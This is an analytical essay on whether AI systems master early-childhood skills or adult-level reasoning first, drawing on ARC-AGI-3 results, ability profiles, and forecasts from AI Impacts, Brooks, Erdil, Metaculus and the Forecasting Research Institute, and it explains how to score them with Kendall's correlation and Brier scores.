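Some tests can't be classed as early or late. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a set of coloured-grid puzzles. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet limited the knowledge required to roughly what Spelke calls core knowledge. The puzzles should require no schooling, but each one needs new reasoning, and many adults get some wrong.

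The human score on the second version of the benchmark depends on how it is calculated. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, which makes the human score 100%. It also reports that people succeeded in 66% of their attempts. A system that scored 80% would be below people by the first measure and above them by the second.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.6 led the early ranking with 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the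 games.

Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Many news reports compared this figure with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. That is still a very large rise on a test that requires only core knowledge.

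The result is most relevant to the learning view, because each game tests whether a system can pick up a new skill from a little experience. Astra evidently can, at least in this setting. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking them. This seems closer to how an engineer works than to how a toddler learns, so Astra may have used a late skill to solve a problem built from early knowledge. The games don't test whether a system keeps the skill afterwards, which continual learning requires.

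When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. The two positions are compatible because the test's games are closed worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' warning that such games don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

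### Ability profiles

An ability profile scores one system on many abilities, which should make its weakest ones easy to see. Hendrycks and colleagues based their profile on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The profile has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scored 100 would count as AGI under their definition.

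| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains that depend most on schooling, but only 28 of the other 70. This seems to support the early view, but the domains don't divide neatly by age. GPT-5 got full marks for everyday common sense, which falls under knowledge in the profile, and for understanding what other people believe. Its zero for storing new memories fits the learning view, since people need that ability at every age.

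The profile also shows where developers use one ability to make up for another, for example by using a long prompt instead of continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Adding the domain scores is harder to justify than listing them. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total of 90 could hide a crippling weakness, and advise people to report the whole profile. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero. Multiplying is closer to the idea that AI becomes general only when it gains its last missing ability, but it would have hidden all the progress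 between the two models.

The profile is badly out of date. In August 2026, the latest result on Hendrycks and colleagues' website was still GPT-5's 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before it uses an ability. This matters for tasks like noticing a mistake, which people are expected to do without being asked.

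Burnell and colleagues proposed a rival in March 2026, but their published profiles describe imaginary systems. They say good tests are still missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowing how well one's own thinking is going. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to build such tests. No leading model has a complete profile yet. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of those tests.

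The rival framework scores a system by the percentage of adults it beats, which could exaggerate weakness in early skills. Suppose 99% of adults can name all ten objects in a set of household photographs. A system that names nine scores below nearly everyone. Now suppose 90% of adults can't answer any of ten calculus questions. A system that answers one beats 90% of adults. Percentiles would make the system look severely deficient at naming objects and very strong at calculus, even though it got nine objects right and only one calculus question. Profiles based on percentiles should therefore also show raw scores.

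### Investment, data and thresholds

Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox mainly describes what AI researchers consider worth working on. Web search seems easy for machines partly because companies have spent heavily on it. A fair comparison should record how much effort has gone into each ability, but it can't simply correct for the difference, because investors also avoid problems that look hopeless.

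The amount of available data has a similar effect, which researchers could reduce by comparing early and late abilities that have similar amounts of recorded data.

| | Plenty of recorded data | Little recorded data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early ability | Naming everyday objects | Feeling that a cup is about to slip |
| Late ability | School mathematics | Running a laboratory for five years |

If machines did well at everything in the left column and badly at everything in the right, data would explain the pattern, and the age at which people acquire each ability would add nothing to the explanation. Current results fit this fairly well. Mental rotation is harder to fit, because a program can generate endless examples of it. General models may have failed at it because they weren't trained on enough of these examples, but the three specially trained models also failed, which suggests that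 the usual kind of training isn't enough.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking even when the results stay the same. Suppose a machine scores 90% on an early task, where adults average 99%, and 60% on a late task, where adults average 30%. It passes only the early task if the threshold is 80% for both, but only the late task if the threshold is the adult average.

| Rule for calling an ability solved | Early task | Late task |
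| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50% success | Solved | Solved |
| At least 80% success | Solved | Unsolved |
| At least the adult average | Unsolved | Solved |
| At least 95% success | Unsolved | Unsolved |

The adult average might be a reasonable standard for a research assistant, because a mathematician can discard its failed attempts, but a robot that carries hot soup needs to succeed at least 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement about which abilities are behind may come from people applying the stricter standard to physical tasks and the looser one to intellectual tasks, often for good practical reasons.

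Software settings can move a score across any of these thresholds. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games, so the new settings shrank the model's gap with people from about 35 points to about 10. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the lower one does seem a poor measure of the model's ability, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

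## Collecting and scoring forecasts of which abilities come first

A forecast that machines will do original research before they can tidy a stranger's kitchen is easier to check than a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2045, which nobody can confirm until then. The forecast about order is settled once machines can do either task, which could be long before general AI. Someone who holds the early view expects kitchen tidying to come last, while someone who holds the late view expects original research to come last. The learning view implies less about the order, since the lack of one general method could hold up both abilities.

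### Asking for an order

Forecasters need tasks specific enough for an outsider to judge. "Manual dexterity" is too vague, but a forecaster could predict when a robot on general sale will be able to clear and wipe the table in at least 90 of 100 homes it has never entered, within 30 minutes and without human help. A comparable task for adult-level reasoning might require an AI system, given only a research question, to write a paper that a named journal accepts, in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The success rates matter because a reliable service can come many years after a first success, as it did with driverless cars.

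The list should contain about as many early-childhood tasks as adult-level ones, and each half should include some tasks that require a robot body and some that don't. If every childhood task needs a robot and every adult one needs only a screen, the order in which AI masters them will show whether robots lag behind software, but not necessarily whether childhood skills are harder for AI than adult reasoning.

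It is also safer to ask each person which of two tasks will come first than to work it out from a group's dates. Imagine that three forecasters give these years:

| Forecaster | Fold laundry | Prove a publishable theorem | Expected first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 2030 | Laundry |
| B | 2035 | 2040 | Laundry |
| C | 2060 | 2029 | Theorem |
| Median | 2035 | 2030 | Theorem |

Two of the three expect laundry first, but the medians put the theorem first. Large surveys combine answers in a more complicated way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the method used by the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so a combined date can differ noticeably from what most respondents believe.

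### Scoring six tasks

Here is an invented forecast, with three late tasks followed by three early ones, and the order in which the tasks later happened.

| Task | Predicted place | Actual place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win a mathematics competition | 1 | 1 |
| Maintain a software project for a month | 2 | 2 |
| Publish original research | 3 | 4 |
| Tidy an unfamiliar kitchen | 4 | 5 |
| Dress a doll | 5 | 6 |
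| Watch a scene and say who knows what | 6 | 3 |

Six tasks make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The forecaster put 12 pairs in the right order and 3 in the wrong order. All three errors involve the last task, which came third. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total:

(12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6

A perfect order scores 1 and an exactly reversed one scores −1. A random order of the six tasks would score 0.6 or better about 7% of the time, since 49 of the 720 possible orders do. With ten tasks, that chance falls below 1%, so a longer list is worth the extra work.

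Nine of the 15 pairs compare an early task with a late one, and only these bear on the early and late views. The forecaster got eight of them right and one wrong, for a score of (8 − 1) / 9 = 0.78. The pairs aren't independent, though. A forecaster who predicted only that late tasks would come before early ones would have got the same eight right.

Forecasters can also give the probability that they have put each pair in the right order. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong, so lower is better. Someone who was 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

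### Tasks nobody has achieved yet

When one task in a pair has happened and the other hasn't, the pair already counts, because the second task can only come later. A pair stays open only if neither task has happened. After two of the six tasks have happened, 9 pairs have an answer and 6 are open. If the forecaster got 8 of the 9 right, the score so far is 0.78, but the final score could be anywhere between these two values:

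All open pairs wrong: (8 − 1 − 6) / 15 ≈ 0.07

All open pairs right: (8 − 1 + 6) / 15 ≈ 0.87

Leaving out the unachieved tasks would be a mistake because it would reduce the 9 pairs to one, but inventing dates for them would be worse.

Researchers also need to separate tasks that machines have failed from tasks that nobody has tried recently. If the last failed test was in 2023 and the first success came in March 2026, machines gained the ability sometime between those dates. When the periods for two abilities overlap, it is usually fairest to call the pair a tie and leave it out of the scoring. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should decide the doubtful cases.

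### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference on general AI, in March 2009. To learn which abilities specialists expected first, the researchers asked them when AI would reach four milestones: solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human ability. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

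Nobody expected superhuman AI to come before the other three milestones, but the attendees disagreed strongly about the order of those three (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011, *How long until human-level AI?*).

One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another said the Turing test needed the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-quality work, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third expert thought the third-grade milestone might come first because better language processing could get a machine through the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

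The third expert was largely right, since language models passed school exams while they still lacked many of a child's abilities. The argument about disguise has held up less well, because language models learn from human writing and so imitate people from the start, without the extra work that was expected. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a human persona, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. This result doesn't settle whether the milestone has been reached, because the organisers told attendees who asked that they should have an hour-long test in mind, which would be harder for a chatbot to game.

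These reasons concern the tests at least as much as the abilities they measure. The survey also does little to separate the early view from the late one, since none of the four milestones needs a body and third grade is already past the age-six cutoff. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about dates. That bias may affect the predicted order of the milestones less, because an optimist could move all the dates earlier together.

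### Laundry, LEGO and mathematics

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about general AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year at which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2042 forecast comes from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The same researchers put the automation of all occupations 56 years later, at 2098.

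These dates can move a long way without any clear reason. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey in 2019, questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Over those three years, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and forecasters can score those answers much sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers 352 researchers gave in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated most of the questions with 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and added some new ones. The years below are the approximate dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each task.

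| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Within 10 years | Not clearly met; robots can fold laundry, but slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | Within 10 years | Not clearly met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | Within 10 years | Apparently met in November 2025 |
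| Wire a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Not met |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2045 | Partly met in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Not asked | 2050 | Claimed in September 2026 |

The Putnam entry is based on a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The next mathematics entry is only partly met. OpenAI's model has proved many new results, but it isn't clear how often the model chose the questions itself.

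The 2016 researchers predicted dates for four of these tasks, in the order laundry, LEGO, Putnam, theorems. If the theorems count as achieved, five of the six pairs can be scored. The researchers were right to put the Putnam before the theorems, but the other four pairs are wrong because they put a physical task before a mathematical one. The score is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6. If the theorems don't count, three pairs can be scored and the result is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33.

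These researchers expected the physical tasks to be easy and the mathematics to be hard, nearly thirty years after *Mind Children* argued the reverse. The 2023 researchers, who made their forecasts when GPT-4 was already on sale, ranked the harder tasks the same way. They expected machines to wire a house ten years before solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

Four tasks out of 32 are too few to judge the whole 2016 survey, and they are among its most striking contrasts. The researchers did much better on poker. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in about four years, and one beat leading professionals in 2019. A fair score would use all 32 tasks, and someone who hadn't seen the forecasts would judge the doubtful ones.

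Survey respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than those in 2022 for 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones, according to a finding quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions stayed the same, so changes in wording don't explain the shift.

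The latest survey's answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Their age makes them less useful as a guide to current opinion but more useful for scoring, because the respondents answered before the results of 2025 and 2026 came in. The sample is a bigger problem. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio.hu reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to.

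### Brooks's goals and dates

In 2018, Brooks set four goals for AI: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He wrote that a two-year-old can recognise an oddly shaped chair, decide whether a rock would do as a seat, and learn what a giraffe is from a single drawing. A four-year-old can follow a conversation among several people and know who is talking to whom without hearing names.

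Brooks gave no dates for these goals and didn't want performance tests for them, because he thinks competitions encourage people to game the rules. He wanted well-informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. His approach avoids tests that a system could pass without having the ability they stand for, but it leaves forecasters with little to check. A panel of judges chosen in advance might be a workable compromise.

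The forecast date for the social goal depends heavily on whether forecasters accept a written test or require the full competence. Brooks illustrates an eight-year-old's understanding with the false-belief task, and in 2023 GPT-4 did about as well as a six-year-old on written versions of it. But Brooks doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand that people exist in the way a six-year-old does. Forecasts under the two standards could therefore differ by at least 27 years.

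His dated predictions go back to 1 January 2018. These are the ones closest to the skills of animals and children, as listed by Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026:

| Prediction | No earlier than |
| --- | --- |
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | 2023 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 |
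| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 |
| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |
| Robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it | 2050 |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He knew of no home robot that could cope with both clutter and even a single step, as three- and four-year-olds can. Four-year-olds can also open doors with handles they have never seen. He added that a nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does with a light parcel. Suction grippers had improved a lot, but hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly.

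He counted the conversational agent as half achieved in 2023 because ChatGPT could talk without falling into recognisable patterns but had no lasting memory of its own. He now thinks such an agent needs a memory of past events and probably a model that keeps updating. If he is right, the missing half of his language prediction is continual learning, which supports the learning view more than the early view.

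A "no earlier than" date is hard to score because only an early success can prove it wrong. A forecaster who gives very late dates for everything will look right for decades. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that his home-robot dates of 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated such a robot in a laboratory. But a lack of progress can't disprove a prediction that something won't happen before 2030, so he seems to have also expected the robots at around those dates. A forecaster who expects an ability to arrive around a given date should give a latest date too, as Brooks did for robot hands ("BY 2040 (I hope!)").

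In the same post, he marked two predictions for 2028 as correct about eighteen months early. One was that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as help getting into bed and washing, before then. The other was that robots wouldn't be carrying parcels from a van into a house. He reasoned that eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He will probably be right, but waiting until 2028 to score the predictions would be better, since robot scores can jump within months, as they did in *RoboDojo*'s simulator.

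Brooks also tracks whether people out of sight are helping a machine. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Waymo said the cars could treat such lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that a surge of requests caused a backlog. A task description should therefore specify whether remote help is allowed, and how much.

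### Erdil's order since December 2024

In December 2024, Erdil predicted an order of automation from his argument about evolution. He put four kinds of work first: the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels and music), and substantial parts of high-level management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. He separated teachers and pharmacists from the mechanics because they work in person but don't need much dexterity.

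Putting four kinds of work before three trades gives 12 pairwise predictions, and the evidence so far favours most of them. AI has progressed furthest in mathematics, and agents can do software tasks that take an expert many hours, while robots mostly fail at simple household tasks in unfamiliar places. The evidence is less clear for scientific research beyond mathematics, since experts rejected both papers that agents wrote about machine learning in 2026. There is very little evidence about management. Erdil expected people to stay in management jobs anyway for legal and social reasons, so scorers should check who does the tasks rather than who has the title.

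He deserves some credit for this, but less than if each pair were a separate prediction. Nearly all the pairs follow from one idea, that AI will be able to do work on a screen before work with the hands. In December 2024, models could already write useful code, while no robot could fix a tap. Simply predicting that whatever was ahead then would finish first would have given almost the same order.

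A forecast should therefore earn credit mainly where it differs from that rule. Erdil makes some predictions of this kind. For example, he expects machines to take over first the jobs with the largest gaps between average and outstanding people, which someone could test by ranking twenty screen-based jobs by that gap. In 2016, the AI Impacts researchers expected AI surgeons by 2053 and publishable theorems six years later, whereas Erdil put mathematical research first and is clearly ahead on that pair.

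### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that publishes and scores people's forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. On 26 July 2026, it listed forecasts of 23 August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900.

The weak version requires one system to pass a Turing test, resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version requires a harder, two-hour Turing test, high scores on a wide range of exam questions, good results on programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

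The gap of just over four years is at best a rough measure of the extra time that forecasters expect physical skill to take. The Turing tests also differ, and a system must meet every condition, so the date depends on whichever condition is met last. If forecasters also expect no system to pass the two-hour test until 2032, the robot requirement does not make the expected date any later.

The gap could also understate the physical difficulty. The weak question limits how many practice exams the system may learn from, so a model trained on most of the internet may not qualify however well it does. The forecast date for that question may partly reflect the time needed to build a system that meets the rules. If the same abilities would arrive in 2027 without those rules, the gap would be more than five years.

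The model car is also not an early-childhood task. A six-year-old couldn't follow its instructions, so robots might manage an easier physical task years earlier. Finally, somewhat different people answer the two questions, and the difference between the two medians isn't the median of the differences that individuals expect. It would be cleaner to ask the same people two questions that were identical except for the robot, and then ask how likely they think the robot is to be the last condition met.

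### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The two expert figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

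This definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It leaves out robots, yet the experts' date is about 18 years later than the date for the Metaculus question that includes a robot. Who answers and how demanding the definition is can evidently affect the forecast date much more than whether physical tasks count.

Some of the panel's questions are about what other panellists will say, which makes the answers easy to misread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a scenario of rapid progress. It originally presented the figure as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the Institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake. The two can differ a lot. For example, an expert might think that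 rapid progress has a 40% chance, that half the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 5% would claim to see it if it didn't. That expert should answer 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

Several of the panel's forecasts can already be scored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experts as giving AI an even chance of reaching 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier, so it would very likely score at least 75% on the easier ones. The experts were probably several years too cautious about mathematics.

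They were also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, an expert who said 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and one who said 30% will get 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Most questions about physical skills will take longer to score, so for now an expert's record will mainly reflect how well they predicted AI's progress on work done on a computer.

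The Institute has suggested that recent benchmark results show its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Moving all the panel's dates earlier by the same number of years could improve some forecasts but make others worse. That would have happened with the 2016 survey, whose date for the Putnam was about 24 years too late and whose date for laundry folding was at least four years too early.
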